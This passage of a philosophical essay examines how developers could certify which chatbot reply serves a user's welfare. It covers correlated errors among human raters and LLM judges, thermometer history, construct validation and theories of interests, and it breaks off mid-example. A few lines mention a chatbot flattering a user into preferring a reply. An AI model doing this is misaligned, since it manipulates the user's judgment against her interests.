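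Adding a criterion that does track welfare may not reveal the problem. Suppose the developer also has users keep diaries, which reflect their interests directly, with 65 percent accuracy and no influence from what sounds sensible. The diary labels correlate only weakly with the labels from the other three criteria, at 0.036, 0.030 and 0.024. The middle column below shows the results of applying the formula to all four criteria.

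| Criterion | Accuracy according to the formula | Accuracy about the person's interests |
|---|---|---|
| Informed judgment | 80% | 56% |
| Hindsight | 75% | 55% |
| Endorsement | 70% | 54% |
| Diary | 53% | 65% |

The formula ranks the best criterion last. Four criteria normally provide enough data to test whether their errors are independent, but these labels would pass the test because the four sets of labels are independent of one another given which reply sounds more sensible. A developer who weighted the criteria by their estimated accuracy would give the diaries almost no weight.

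### When different methods share a mistake

Developers who choose criteria that work in very different ways may still not get independent evidence. The philosophers Stegenga and Menon argue in *Robustness and Independent Evidence* (2017) that evidence can come from different materials or theories and still fail to be independent given the truth of the hypothesis, which is the kind of independence that justifies multiplying the odds.

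They also show that two pieces of evidence can support a hypothesis less together than either does alone. For example, a user's immediate praise and her later praise might each be mild evidence that a reply helped her. But if she gives both mainly when she trusts the chatbot completely, and harmful replies lead to such trust more often than helpful ones, then both together are weaker evidence than either alone.

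Stegenga and Menon describe how biologists in the 1950s and 1960s came to believe that bacteria contain a structure called the mesosome. They saw it with both electron and light microscopes, after preserving the bacteria in several ways, and biochemists purified and tested it. Most scientists now think it was an artifact, partly because what they saw changed when they preserved bacteria in newer ways.

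Wimsatt's own example concerns group selection, the idea that evolution can favor some groups of organisms over others. Biologists with different views had built twelve mathematical models, and almost all implied that group selection would rarely matter. Michael Wade then found a strong effect in experiments with flour beetles. When he went back to the models, he found five unrealistic assumptions that each worked against group selection. Every model made at least three of them, and five models made all five. Wimsatt calls this kind of agreement "pseudorobustness".

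The beetle experiments gave Wade a reason to look for a shared mistake. A developer whose criteria all favor the critical reply has no comparable experiments, but she can still look for assumptions that the criteria share. For example, if the informed user, the editor and the later user all relied on the same article about agents, they may all have mistaken the odds at one agency for the odds of ever being published.

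### Shared errors among human raters

Human raters often make the same mistakes. Campbell and Fiske cite a 1920 finding by the psychologist E. L. Thorndike that ratings of teachers' intelligence and voice quality correlated at 0.63. Thorndike thought this unreasonably high and attributed it to a halo effect, in which a rater's general impression of a person influences every specific rating. A user who likes a chatbot's manner might rate its reply as accurate, helpful and good for her. Treating these ratings as three agreeing labels would count the same impression three times.

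Different raters can also share an error. Walter and Irwig note that clinicians with similar training are likely to make similar mistakes on the same patients. The usual methods then underestimate everyone's error rates, and may make a competent clinician look inaccurate because their errors differ from the others'. In one of their examples, three experienced readers checked chest X-rays of 1,692 asbestos workers for thickening of the lining around the lungs. The method estimated that two readers missed about 24 and 25 percent of cases and the third missed 36 percent. The third reader may have been less accurate, but Walter and Irwig point out that the other two may have made the same mistakes as each other.

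Mixing easy and hard cases also makes the criteria's errors correlated. Suppose three criteria are always right about televisions and no better than coin tosses about novels, and a developer has equal numbers of both. Each criterion is right 75 percent of the time overall. But because the criteria always agree on televisions, every correlation rises to 0.50, and the formula gives each criterion an accuracy of about 85 percent. All three would agree on a quarter of the novels by chance, and those unanimous labels would be right only half the time.

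### Shared errors among AI judges

Developers increasingly use language models as judges, and could apply a dozen of them to Ana's replies. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested how independent such judges are. They compared multiple-choice answers from 71 models, looking at questions that two models both got wrong. With three wrong options, the two would have picked the same one a third of the time by chance, but they did so about 60 percent of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies.

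Kim and colleagues also used some of the models to judge others. The judges overrated models that were less accurate than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same answer.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) estimated how much information a panel of models acting as judges provides. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of r, the panel is worth about n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent judges. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise that number above about 2.6.

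The nine judges were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and wrong on 9.1 percent of those. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02 percent. Dawid and Skene's method didn't help, as one would expect, since it relies on judges making independent errors. It was right 70.7 percent of the time, compared with 72.0 percent for a simple majority vote.

Stronger models have not removed the problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, gave pairs of replies to three models from different companies, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Each model picked the better reply 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth only about 1.4 independent judges. A panel of six leading models and five weaker ones was worth 3.8 independent judges, but its majority vote was less accurate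 than that of the three strong models alone (91.5 percent compared with 93.3 percent).

A panel can still be useful. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of AI-generated labels for online shopping, used 21 combinations of models and prompts as judges. It estimated that they were equivalent to only 2.6 independent judges, but the panel did better than any single member. In Kohli's tests, by contrast, the best single judge roughly matched the panel on one set of questions and beat it on two others.

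People seem to share fewer errors with each other than language models do. Kohli estimated, assuming that annotators are interchangeable, that ten human annotators were equivalent to between four and six independent ones. But Kohli took the majority view of 100 human annotators as the right answer, so the comparison can show only how far individuals depart from common opinion. A mistake that most people make would have counted as correct.

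Checking for contradictions can reveal some shared errors even when the correct answers are unknown. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) gave pairs of models opposite claims, for instance that 61 is less than 72 and that it is greater. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. But if both reject the true claim and accept the false one, their answers are consistent and the check misses the error. A developer could similarly ask two judges whether the critical reply is better for Ana than the encouraging one, and then whether the encouraging one is better. This would catch judges who say yes to both questions, but not judges who consistently favor the wrong reply.

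Gorbett and colleagues also found that pairing models from different families, rather than the same family, lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 on one measure, but lowered the rate at which both accepted a false claim only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. Two judges can accept the same false claim just because each makes many errors, so making their errors less alike removes only part of the problem.

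Hossain and colleagues recommend measuring shared errors on a small set of examples with trusted answers. This is good advice where such answers exist. A developer could collect a hundred conversations about televisions with known features and find out which judges accept the same false claims. The results would be weak evidence of how those judges assess conversations about novels, where they may share a bias toward criticism that can't be detected by checking product specifications.

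### What disagreement can reveal

Comparing several criteria is much better at finding errors that affect only one of them. In the shopping study by Liang and colleagues, immediate ratings conflicted with hindsight ratings, which exposed an error that collecting more immediate ratings would only have repeated.

Wimsatt explains why such conflicts are useful. If two instruments give different readings of what is supposed to be the same thing, either they are measuring different things or at least one is distorting what it measures. Investigating the conflict can improve our understanding of both the instruments and the thing itself. He adds that how much we learn depends on how much we already know. Liang and colleagues knew what each television could do, so they could tell which rating was wrong.

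The colostomy patients are a harder case. Their reports of happiness conflict with what they would give up for a reversal. One of these answers may be distorted, or the two may measure different things. The disagreement is a good reason not to treat either answer as a complete measure of welfare, but researchers can't determine from it which answer matters more.

A majority vote would discard this information. Wimsatt describes how scientists sharpened satellite pictures of Mars by combining many images, so that random noise averaged out. The process also removed Mars's moon Deimos, which was in a different place in each image. The scientists could restore it because they already knew it existed. If two criteria favor the critical reply and Ana's own account of her evenings favors the encouraging one, a vote might remove either a rater's error or the only evidence of what she would lose in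 a year of revision.

A developer can also use Campbell and Fiske's idea of comparing one quality with another to test a specific suspicion about what the criteria have in common, such as that they all track what sounds sensible. She could ask separate raters only which reply in each pair sounds more sensible, then calculate the correlation between informed judgment and hindsight separately for the pairs where they chose the critical reply and the pairs where they chose the encouraging one. If the three criteria respond only to what sounds sensible, and the raters judge this accurately, the correlation should fall from 0.30 to zero within each group. If the criteria track the person's interests instead, it should fall only to about 0.29.

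This test could seriously weaken the case for a label that had seemed well supported, but it works only for rival explanations that the developer has thought of and can measure. Campbell and Fiske suggest that, in practice, researchers can at most hope for evidence that measures of a trait agree more than their shared methods would explain. If the correlation stayed at 0.29, the developer could conclude that something besides sounding sensible lay behind the labels. That might be the users' interests or a shared belief that finishing a novel is worth more than enjoying one's evenings.

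## Whether welfare can be measured without a prior standard, as temperature was

Early thermometers disagreed, and scientists had no certified thermometer to show which one was right. They learned to measure temperature anyway, so a skeptic who says that nobody can certify a welfare label without a prior standard has to explain why welfare is different.

### How scientists came to trust thermometers

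The philosopher Hasok Chang told this history in a 2004 book. According to *Inventing Temperature*, a set of NYU course notes on the book, the difficulty began with liquids that expand at different rates. Suppose we fill one thermometer with mercury, one with alcohol and one with water, mark each at 0 in melting ice and 100 in boiling water, and divide the space between the marks evenly. When the mercury thermometer reads 50, the alcohol one reads 44 and the water one 26.

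To find out which is right, we need the law that connects a liquid's volume with its temperature. But we can't test that law without a thermometer we already trust. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement. We infer a quantity X that we can't observe from a quantity Y that we can, using a law X = f(Y), but we can't discover f by experiment without already knowing values of X.

In 1772, Jean-André De Luc tried to test thermometers without already having a reliable one. He mixed equal amounts of ice-cold and boiling water, which he assumed would end up halfway between the two temperatures. On his scale, which put boiling water at 80, the mixture should have been at 40. The mercury thermometer read 38.6, the alcohol one 33.7 and the water one 19.2, so De Luc declared mercury the best. His calculation assumed that water takes the same amount of heat to warm by one degree whether it is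 cold or hot. John Dalton argued from one theory of heat that such mixtures must be hotter than De Luc had calculated, and René-Just Haüy argued from another that they must be cooler. They could not settle the matter without a reliable thermometer, which De Luc's experiment was supposed to identify.

In the 1840s Henri Victor Regnault set a more modest test. If a type of thermometer gives true temperatures, all thermometers of that type must at least agree in the same conditions, a requirement he called comparability. Mercury thermometers failed at high temperatures because the glass expands too. When an air thermometer read 350 degrees, a mercury thermometer made of crystal from Choisy-le-Roi read 360.5 and one made of ordinary glass read 354. Two air thermometers filled to different densities stayed within 0.3 degrees of each other up to about 340. Regnault could therefore reject mercury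 without relying on any theory of heat.

Regnault did have to assume that a body has only one temperature at a time, which Chang calls the principle of single value. Neither logic nor experience can prove this principle, but Chang thinks we cannot accept anything that violates it as a real physical quantity. Regnault also didn't show that air expands evenly as it warms. A thermometer filled with another gas read almost 3 degrees lower than an air thermometer at about 320 degrees. He was lucky to get a clear result, since several types of thermometer might have passed his test and still disagreed. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* calls comparability a minimal condition and says Regnault had to judge when the agreement was good enough to build on.

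Chang calls this way of making progress epistemic iteration. As The HPS Podcast explains, inquirers start from an imperfect position and use what they learn to correct it. People first trusted thermometers because the readings roughly matched what felt hot and cold. Later they trusted thermometers over their own sense of touch. The same lukewarm water can feel hot or cold depending on what the skin touched before. Regnault even used mercury thermometers inside his air thermometers, to measure the temperature of the air in some thin connecting tubes. The tubes held so little air that an error there hardly affected the result.

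Physicists later found a definition of temperature that did not depend on any particular fluid. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, based it on an ideal heat engine that could run equally well in reverse. If the engine takes in heat Q₁ at temperature T₁ and gives off heat Q₂ at temperature T₂, then T₁/T₂ = Q₁/Q₂. An engine that takes in 400 units of heat and gives off 300 works between temperatures in the ratio 4 to 3, whatever substance it contains. Physicists could then work out how far a real air thermometer departs from this scale and correct its readings.

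### Testing a measure by what it predicts

Psychologists have tried to follow this example. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) considers how to check a test of something like anxiety when no existing measure is good enough to serve as the standard. It proposes construct validation, in which researchers state a theory of how anxiety relates to other things, predict what scores the test should produce if it measures anxiety, and check those predictions against the actual scores.

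In their illustration, scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. The scores also correlate at 0.45 with how tense the students seem to their fraternity brothers and at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with career aims or social class. Anxiety explains this pattern better than ambition does, although none of the measures is a definitive standard for anxiety.

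Cronbach and Meehl compare this process to the history of the thermometer and say that we can lift ourselves "by our bootstraps". Psychologists first valued Alfred Binet's intelligence test because children's scores tended to agree with their teachers' opinions. By 1955, if three teachers complained that a child with an IQ of 135 was stupid, psychologists would look for something that had distorted the teachers' judgment. A developer might hope that a welfare measure will likewise one day be trusted over the user judgments it was built on.

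The method requires people to share a theory. Cronbach and Meehl imagine one psychologist who takes aggressiveness to mean open assault and another who includes repressed hostility. Evidence that convinces the second psychologist that a test measures aggressiveness will convince the first that it doesn't. Similarly, if a welfare measure rose whenever people got what they wanted, even if they felt no better, a preference theorist would count this in the measure's favor and a hedonist would count it against.

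In *Is Construct Validation Valid?*, Alexandrova and Haybron (2016) accept that construct validation follows the same logic as Chang's account of temperature, and they think the method is defensible in principle. They object that well-being researchers rely on statistics and avoid the theory the method needs.

Alexandrova and Haybron discuss the Satisfaction with Life Scale, a popular five-item questionnaire. Its creators found that a single factor accounted for 66 percent of the variation in people's answers, which suggests that the items measure the same thing. They also reported that the scores of 53 elderly people in Illinois correlated at 0.43 with interviewers' ratings of how active they were and how far they directed their own learning. That is adequate by the field's standards. But nearly all the things that seem good in life correlate with one another, so very different measures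 can pass such tests. Alexandrova and Haybron point out that people's evaluations of their lives correlate more closely with income, while their reports of how they feel correlate more closely with whether they have friends to count on and were treated with respect the day before. Some researchers prefer life evaluations because they respond more to circumstances such as income. But if hedonism is true, the weaker response of the feeling measures may show that well-being doesn't depend much on those circumstances.

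Their other example is the Positive and Negative Affect Scale, which asks whether people feel "attentive", "alert" or "strong" but not whether they feel joy, sadness or peace of mind. The psychologists who designed it started with a long list of English mood words and used statistics to select the words that added distinct information, whether or not those moods mattered much to anyone's life.

Alexandrova and Haybron don't try to establish how common these failures are, though both questionnaires are very widely used. Schimmack adds in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists carry out the tests Cronbach and Meehl recommended, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown. Better statistics would help with Schimmack's complaint. To answer Alexandrova and Haybron, researchers would also have to explain why what they measure matters for well-being, and so show its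 "normative validity".

### What people would choose and what would make them happier

If choices and happiness were two thermometers for welfare, we could first check how often they agree. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) made this comparison in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, using the survey from which Ferreira took the question of what people would want themselves to choose. The 2,699 participants were 1,066 patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, 1,000 American adults reached by telephone, and 633 Cornell students. In the imaginary choice between pay and sleep, one job paid $80,000 and allowed 7.5 hours of sleep, and the other paid $140,000 and allowed 6. Most participants answered both which option they would choose and which would give them a happier or more satisfying life.

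Benjamin and colleagues asked people to predict their happiness because nobody choosing an option knows how happy it will make them. If the researchers had compared choices with later happiness, some of the disagreement would have come from bad forecasts.

The two answers agreed 83 percent of the time. *Do People Seek to Maximize Happiness?* (Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues, 2010), an earlier version of the paper, describes the pattern in the disagreements in more detail. In the choice between the two jobs, 12 percent of the Denver patients expected to be happier with more sleep but would take the money, and only 1 percent said the opposite. Among the students who expected a difference in happiness, the figures were 23 and 1 percent. In all seven decisions that involved money, participants who answered both questions chose the option with more money more often than they expected it to make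 them happier.

Careless answers would not lean so heavily in one direction. The students also rated how each option would affect eleven other parts of their lives. Once happiness was taken into account, the four that best explained their choices were a sense of purpose, control over their lives, their family's happiness and social status. When Benjamin and colleagues asked the students about their conflicting answers, only 7 percent called them a mistake.

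The 83 percent figure depends on which decisions Benjamin and colleagues asked about, so it is not a general rate of accuracy. Choices and expected happiness conflicted in only 5 percent of answers about whether to eat an apple or an orange. They conflicted most often in decisions like those the students had called important, such as whether to follow a passion or a practical career. Small changes to a decision also affected how often they conflicted. In a choice between making art that would outlive them and better-paid commercial art, 3 percent of people gave conflicting answers when the commercial job paid $42,000 and 17 percent did when it paid $80,000.

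The gaps were smaller on average when some people answered only the question about choice and others only the one about happiness, and they changed direction in three of the students' ten decisions. The gap remained in the decision between money and sleep, where 66 percent of students said they would choose the better-paid job and 46 percent of another group expected it to make them happier. All of the choices were hypothetical, so real ones might differ.

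A hedonist could say that the students who would take the money would be making themselves worse off. A preference theorist could say that they understand the trade and that the happiness question leaves out some of what they want.

### Ratings without units

Benjamin and colleagues asked people to compare two options side by side. Most surveys instead ask people to rate their happiness on a scale, such as 1 to 7, and researchers compare the ratings of different people or of the same person at different times. Bernheim objects that the numbers have no units. People have to decide what each number means, and may decide differently after their lives change.

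For example, someone might use 4 for a life that is typical for her and adjust from there. If W is her actual well-being and N is the level she regards as normal, her rating is 4 + W − N. Suppose W is 10 and N is 9 before an operation, so she reports 5. If she reports 5 again a year later, the operation may have left both numbers unchanged, or it may have lowered her well-being to 7 and her idea of normal to 6. Her rating would stay the same however far her well-being fell, if her standard fell equally far. Bernheim argues that without further assumptions, even with ideal data, we could not distinguish a change in well-being from a change in how someone uses the scale. He suspects that a change in how they use the scale explains the colostomy patients' reports of happiness.

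In pilot surveys with the economist James Andreoni, Bernheim also found signs that people report being happier than they are. Very few rated their current happiness below 4 out of 7, though many rated times in their past that low. People asked how happy they would report feeling after a misfortune also gave higher numbers than a separate group asked how happy they would feel.

Early thermometers had a similar defect. The NYU notes quote the astronomer Edmond Halley, who complained in 1693 that each maker kept his own standards "without any agreement or reference to one another". Scientists solved this with fixed points such as melting ice, after much work to show that those points were fixed. A fixed point for welfare would be an experience known to be equally good for different people, or for one person before and after her life changed. A researcher who asked everyone to rate the same event,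 such as a week with a bad cold, and adjusted their other ratings to match would be assuming that the cold is equally bad for all of them, which is the sort of comparison the ratings were supposed to provide.

Ana can avoid the problem by comparing her two replies in one sitting, because she then applies one standard to both. But a developer still can't directly compare the ratings of the two later Anas.

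### Where the comparison with temperature breaks down

In one way, a welfare label demands less than a thermometer reading, because it records only which option is better, not by how much. Mercury and alcohol thermometers gave different sizes for temperature differences, but when one rose, so did the other. Long before Regnault, anyone could use either to find out which of two baths was hotter. People who measure welfare have a harder problem than De Luc had in this respect, because their measures can differ even on which option is better. In the survey by Benjamin and colleagues, choices and expected happiness ranked the options in opposite orders about one time in six, and more often in important decisions, so a developer can't simply use the cheapest measure.

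Measuring people's well-being may change it, just as a thermometer changes the temperature of what it measures. If we put a thermometer at 20 degrees into a cup of tea at 80, and the tea takes 50 times as much heat to warm by a degree as the thermometer does, both settle at (50 × 80 + 20)/51, or about 78.8 degrees. We can calculate this error or reduce it by using a smaller thermometer. The effect of a question is harder to correct. Bernheim thinks that someone who is worried about money, enjoying a glass of wine and itching from a mosquito bite may have no overall level of well-being in mind until a researcher asks for one. She then weighs these things against each other, perhaps differently each time. If he is right, she had no answer before the question, so there is no earlier value to recover.

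This would undermine Regnault's test as well. He could treat disagreement between two mercury thermometers as a fault because he assumed there was only one temperature to find. If Ana's desires are unsettled, as Thoma thinks desires can be, a good measure might give different results on different days, and a developer who insisted on comparability would reject it but accept a measure that always favored the longer reply.

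There may also be more than one quantity to measure. *A Reformed Division of Labor for the Science of Well-Being* (2022) discusses the view that "well-being" means different things in different contexts, such as medicine and economics. It also argues that better instruments will remove some disagreements between measures, but not those that arise because researchers are measuring different things. Physicists made progress by separating heat from temperature, since melting ice absorbs heat without getting warmer. Psychologists might similarly learn to measure pleasure, life satisfaction and success in getting what one wants, each very accurately. A developer who has to mark one of Ana's replies as better would still need to combine these measurements.

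To anchor welfare as temperature was anchored, researchers would need a theory that defines welfare independently of any particular measure and predicts when each measure will go wrong. Neuroscientists might develop such a theory of pleasure and find, for instance, that colostomy patients feel as much pleasure as before the operation, or that they feel less and have changed how they use the scale. Either finding would answer Bernheim's question for a hedonist, but a preference theorist could still deny that it showed how well the patients' lives were going.

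Physicists could settle comparable disagreements. Someone who insisted that alcohol expands evenly would have had to explain why gases, melting metals and heat engines all seemed to behave less regularly on the alcohol scale. Someone who denies that pleasure is the same as welfare has no similar irregularity to explain, because they can still make every prediction that a hedonist makes.

Evidence can still change people's minds about what matters. A preference theorist who learned that people often got what they had wanted and found it empty might decide to count only some desires. A hedonist might doubt their view on learning what colostomy patients would give up for a reversal. Theories of interests and measures of welfare could therefore correct each other, as Alexandrova and Haybron hope, and the lack of a certified starting point doesn't show that they can't improve. But the same experiments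 could eventually test the claims of both De Luc and his rivals. A hedonist and a preference theorist, by contrast, could each refine their own measures for a century, explain all of each other's data, and still give Ana's two replies opposite labels.

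## How much theory of interests a criterion has to assume

A hedonist and a preference theorist may disagree about Ana's replies even when both have measured everything correctly, because they make different assumptions about how a measurement relates to her interests.

*Ethics and technique in welfare economics* distinguishes appealing to an ethical theory of well-being from using a particular measure of utility in practice. An economist can use choices as a measure without believing that satisfying preferences is what makes a life go well. But if she calls the result a welfare label, she has to say why people's choices are a guide to what is good for them, and that requires some assumption about their interests.

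### The assumption behind each criterion

The same demand applies to every criterion. The table lists what a developer would have to assume in each case, with an example where the assumption may be false.

| Criterion | What the developer assumes | Where this may be false |
|---|---|---|
| The person's own choice | She seeks her own benefit and judges it well | Norma splits money equally to avoid responsibility for her friend's loss |
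| Characterization failure | The developer knows which features of the options matter to her, and she ranks them correctly once she understands them | Shoppers may mind paying the government as well as the price |
| Unambiguous choice relation | Frames don't affect her welfare, and no bias affects every trusted frame | Raters may prefer flattery wherever it appears on the screen |
| An expert's verdict | The expert wants what she wants | An editor may not mind losing her evenings to revision |
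| Her own informed verdict | Facts improve her desires without replacing them | Reading about agents may make Ana care more about publication |
| Hindsight | Her later standards are the right ones for judging the reply | Each later Ana is glad of the reply she followed |
| Endorsement | What she endorses when asked is good for her | Norah may endorse the Snickers before lunch and the apple afterward |
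| Consistency | She removes conflicts by changing the mistaken choice | A participant may change the choice that was right |
| Reported happiness | Pleasure is what matters, and she keeps using the scale in the same way | Colostomy patients may have changed what they count as normal |
| Agreement among criteria | The criteria agree because they track her interests | They may all track what sounds sensible |

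Researchers can test some of these assumptions, for example by finding out whether pharmacists and other shoppers want the same things from a headache remedy. But no survey could show that Ana's standards a year from now are the right ones for judging a reply she reads today.

### Thin and thick theories

A theory of interests is thin if it makes few claims about what is good for people, and thick if it specifies particular goods and how to weigh them. A very thin theory is that nobody is better off for paying $950 for a dishwasher when an equally good one costs $770. A much thicker one is that a published novel is worth more to a writer than a year of free evenings. Thick theories rank more pairs of options, but more people reject them.

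Bernheim assumes fairly little about what is in people's interests, because he corrects only their judgments about means and defers to their direct judgments about ends. *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, finds two separate arguments for this deference in Bernheim's work. One is that people have private knowledge of how they feel. The other is that a person's views about her life should prevail because the life is hers.

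Sunstein objects that few of the judgments that matter for policy are direct. People may value friendship for its own sake, but they hardly value apples that way. A chooser also has to predict how she will feel, so knowing how she feels now is not enough. Ana knows how criticism feels today, but not how she would feel after six months of acting on it. Bernheim could reply that once Norma has tasted both fruits, there is nothing left to correct in her preference for apples, whether or not we call it direct. This reply seems right about fruit, but not about a choice that involves a year of revision.

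The argument that Ana's life is her own has a different problem. It justifies letting her decide but doesn't certify her decision. Thoma (2020) explains in *Wellbeing and Human Development* that an economist can defer to people without believing that their attitudes determine what is good for them. She might defer because she respects their autonomy, or because she knows little about what is good for them. Both are sound reasons to let Ana decide, but the first applies even when she chooses badly, and the second establishes only that she is a better judge than the developer. If she were right 60 percent of the time and the developer 50 percent, the developer should defer to her, but 40 percent of the labels would still be wrong.

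### Preferences as evidence, and values instead of preferences

Hausman also defers to preferences without holding that welfare consists in satisfying them. On his evidential view, a person's preferences are evidence of her welfare when she is trying to benefit herself and is a good judge of how to do it. The first condition is needed because preferences, as Hausman (2023) describes them in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, are rankings that take in everything the person considers relevant. Ana might prefer the critical reply because she promised a friend that she would make the book as good as she could. Her preference would then reflect her promise as well as her own good, and a developer who treated it as a welfare label would be confusing the two.

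Checking the second condition seems to require a theory of welfare, which is Fumagalli's objection to views of this kind. A defender of Hausman could answer that we can check people's judgment in cases where nobody disputes what is good for them. If Ana reliably picks the cheaper of two identical dishwashers and avoids shops that have cheated her, we have some reason to think she judges her interests well. This answer works for choices similar to the ones we checked. It gives us much more reason to trust her choice of a television than her choice between two ways of spending a year.

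In 2015 the philosophers Daniel Haybron and Valerie Tiberius proposed that policymakers should defer to people's values, whichever theory of well-being is true. Fumagalli (2022), in *Preferences versus opportunities*, classes this as a separate approach because it bases policy on values "as opposed to" preferences. Deferring to values has an advantage over counting every preference. If Norah values her health but buys cigarettes, a government that taxes cigarettes can claim to be acting on her values.

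The proposal is mainly about what a government may do to people who disagree about the good life, and it is attractive as an answer to that question. A government that follows Norah's values respects her even if those values are bad for her, so the proposal can't by itself show that a label based on her values is correct. It may also fail to produce a label, because Ana may hold values that favor different replies.

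### Declaring the analyst's values

Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2026), in *Inferring welfare from inconsistent choices*, argue that analysts can't avoid relying on values and should state which ones they use. They define three:

- Normative individualism: one option can be better for a person than another only if she would choose it over the other in at least one context, and it must be better if she would choose it in every context.
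- Normative context-independence: what is better for her is the same in every context.
- Consumer sovereignty: whatever she chooses in a context is better for her in that context.

If someone always chooses salad over a sandwich, normative individualism implies that salad is better for her in every context. Her welfare ranking is then stable and matches her choices, so normative individualism, consumer sovereignty and context-independence are all satisfied. But Norman chooses the salad at 1 p.m. and the sandwich at 4 p.m. Consumer sovereignty implies that each lunch is better for him at the hour when he chooses it, while context-independence requires the same lunch to be better at both hours. An analyst has to give up one of these two values, and giving up either is compatible with normative individualism.

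Lecouteux and Mitrouchev want to keep normative individualism but weaken consumer sovereignty. They call the result consumer autonomy, under which an analyst treats a choice as a guide to a person's welfare only if that person knows about every irrelevant influence on it. They imagine a voter considering a politician named Smith, whose supporters have artificially raised his visibility on social media. This affects the vote, but the voter doesn't know it does and wouldn't consider visibility a reason to vote for anyone. An analyst shouldn't defer to this vote until the voter learns of the influence. Even that may not be enough, because someone with poor self-control can know exactly what is influencing her and still be unable to resist it.

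This is a useful test for chatbots, since users often don't notice how much a reply's tone affects them. A developer could tell Ana that people tend to prefer warmly worded replies, then ask her to compare her two replies again. But the developer first has to decide whether warmth is irrelevant. If warmth helps Ana keep writing, it is part of what makes the encouraging reply good for her. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev acknowledge that the theorist decides which features are relevant. In their example, the theorist thinks it matters that Smith manipulates social media, but the voter might consider this an acceptable part of campaigning.

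They suggest that people can discover irrelevant influences by considering a choice from several contexts. Joe could consider the cake as he sees it in the cafeteria and in front of the mirror. He may well learn something from this, but he still has to decide which view is his own. In *Reconciling normative and behavioural economics*, Lecouteux traces disagreements about threats to autonomy to different conceptions of the self. Someone who identifies Joe with his long-term plans will see the cafeteria display as a threat, while someone who identifies him with his present desires may see the plans as the threat.

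Normative individualism is also a stronger assumption than it looks. If a bias affects Ana in every context, she will always choose the worse reply, and a developer who accepts normative individualism will have to record that reply as better. When an analyst declares this value, readers learn where the label came from and can reject it for a stated reason. This is useful, but it doesn't show that the label is right.

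### Whether any method is neutral

Kolmar (2026), in *The Hidden Objectivism of Revealed-Preference Welfare Economics*, goes further and argues that no usable method of inferring welfare from behavior can be neutral about what people ought to value. Kolmar identifies five matters that behavior leaves open, and calls them together the "triangulation problem", which has nothing to do with agreement among criteria. An analyst has to settle each of them before ranking anything:

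- How to divide up the alternatives. A salad ordered at 1 p.m. and a salad ordered at 4 p.m. may or may not be the same option.
- Which preferences to count. Norma's concern for her friend might be part of her welfare or something separate from it.
- What rule people follow when they choose. Norman and Norma disagreed about this even though they predicted the same choices.
- The "social technology", presumably the arrangements that turn people's choices into outcomes.
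- How preferences relate to experience. Getting what one wants may feel quite unlike what one expected.

Kolmar adds that people often have no experience of new alternatives, as Ana has none of working at a small press.

Kolmar concludes from this that a method definite enough to rank people's options can't be neutral about values. Kolmar also concludes that economists who infer welfare from choices are objectivists without admitting it, because their methods contain claims about what is good for people regardless of what those people think.

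The case against neutrality is convincing, and work on incomplete preferences supports it. *Incomplete Preferences, Well-Being Measurement, and the Identification of the Worst-Off* (Burone and Decancq, 2026) shows that when people can't compare all their options, an analyst can place their well-being only within a range. Any procedure that turns these ranges into a complete ranking requires a substantive value judgment. Suppose Norma's well-being lies somewhere between 3 and 5, and Norman's is exactly 3.5. Norma is worse off if we compare their lowest possible levels, but Norman is worse off if we compare midpoints, and their preferences don't determine which comparison to use.

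The charge of hidden objectivism is harder to defend as a claim about every case. When Bernheim assumes that Norma cares about the fruit and not the color of the box, he is making a substantive claim about her attitudes. It could be false, but that depends on what Norma cares about, not on whether fruit is objectively better than color. A preference theorist can make many such assumptions and remain a preference theorist. Kolmar's charge is stronger where the person has no settled attitude. If Ana has never settled how much encouragement matters to her compared with criticism, an analyst who ranks the replies anyway can't be reporting her attitudes.

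### Ranking opportunities instead

Sugden stops ranking options by welfare. Economists used to defend markets by saying that markets give consumers what they prefer. *Disengaging liberalism from rationality* describes how this defense weakened when psychologists found that choices depend on framing. Sugden thinks that a wider range of options is good for people even if their preferences are unstable. In his theory, a person is responsible for all her actions, past, present and future, so Joe doesn't need protection from what he will want in the cafeteria.

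Sugden's criterion still relies on a thin theory of interests, namely that having more options is good for people. As Fumagalli points out, it also ranks very few situations, because it compares two sets of options only when one contains everything in the other.

If we extend the theory by counting options, near-copies count as much as options that really differ. Suppose a developer offers Ana the encouraging reply and a copy of it with one adjective changed. She now has two options, where the critical reply alone would give her one, but she has gained almost nothing. To avoid this, the developer has to measure how different the options are. Fumagalli argues that this is hard to do without using people's preferences, which Sugden wanted to leave out.

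Lecouteux and Mitrouchev also object that Sugden's approach offers no clear test for telling manipulation from ordinary selling. A baker who puts the nicest desserts in the window is only selling them well, but a supermarket that releases a scent to change shoppers' moods seems to be doing something worse, even though both leave the customer's options unchanged. A chatbot that flatters Ana into preferring one of two replies also leaves both available to her.

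### Conditional certificates

A developer who can't avoid assuming a theory of interests could attach the theory to each label. The certificate would then be conditional: if theory T is true and the facts are F, option A is better for the person than option B. Economists and philosophers could check this certificate without agreeing on T.

For example, in Ana's case we can add Reply H to the encouraging reply E, the critical reply F, and F+ with its note about a repeated paragraph. Reply H is the same as E but also recommends a company that charges $3,000 to submit novels to agents and never submits them.

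We also need some facts. Suppose that a developer could somehow establish how each year would go:

- After E, Ana has eight good months, each worth 3 units of pleasure, and four months of refusals, each worth −2. The total is 16. She ends the year halfway through a second novel.
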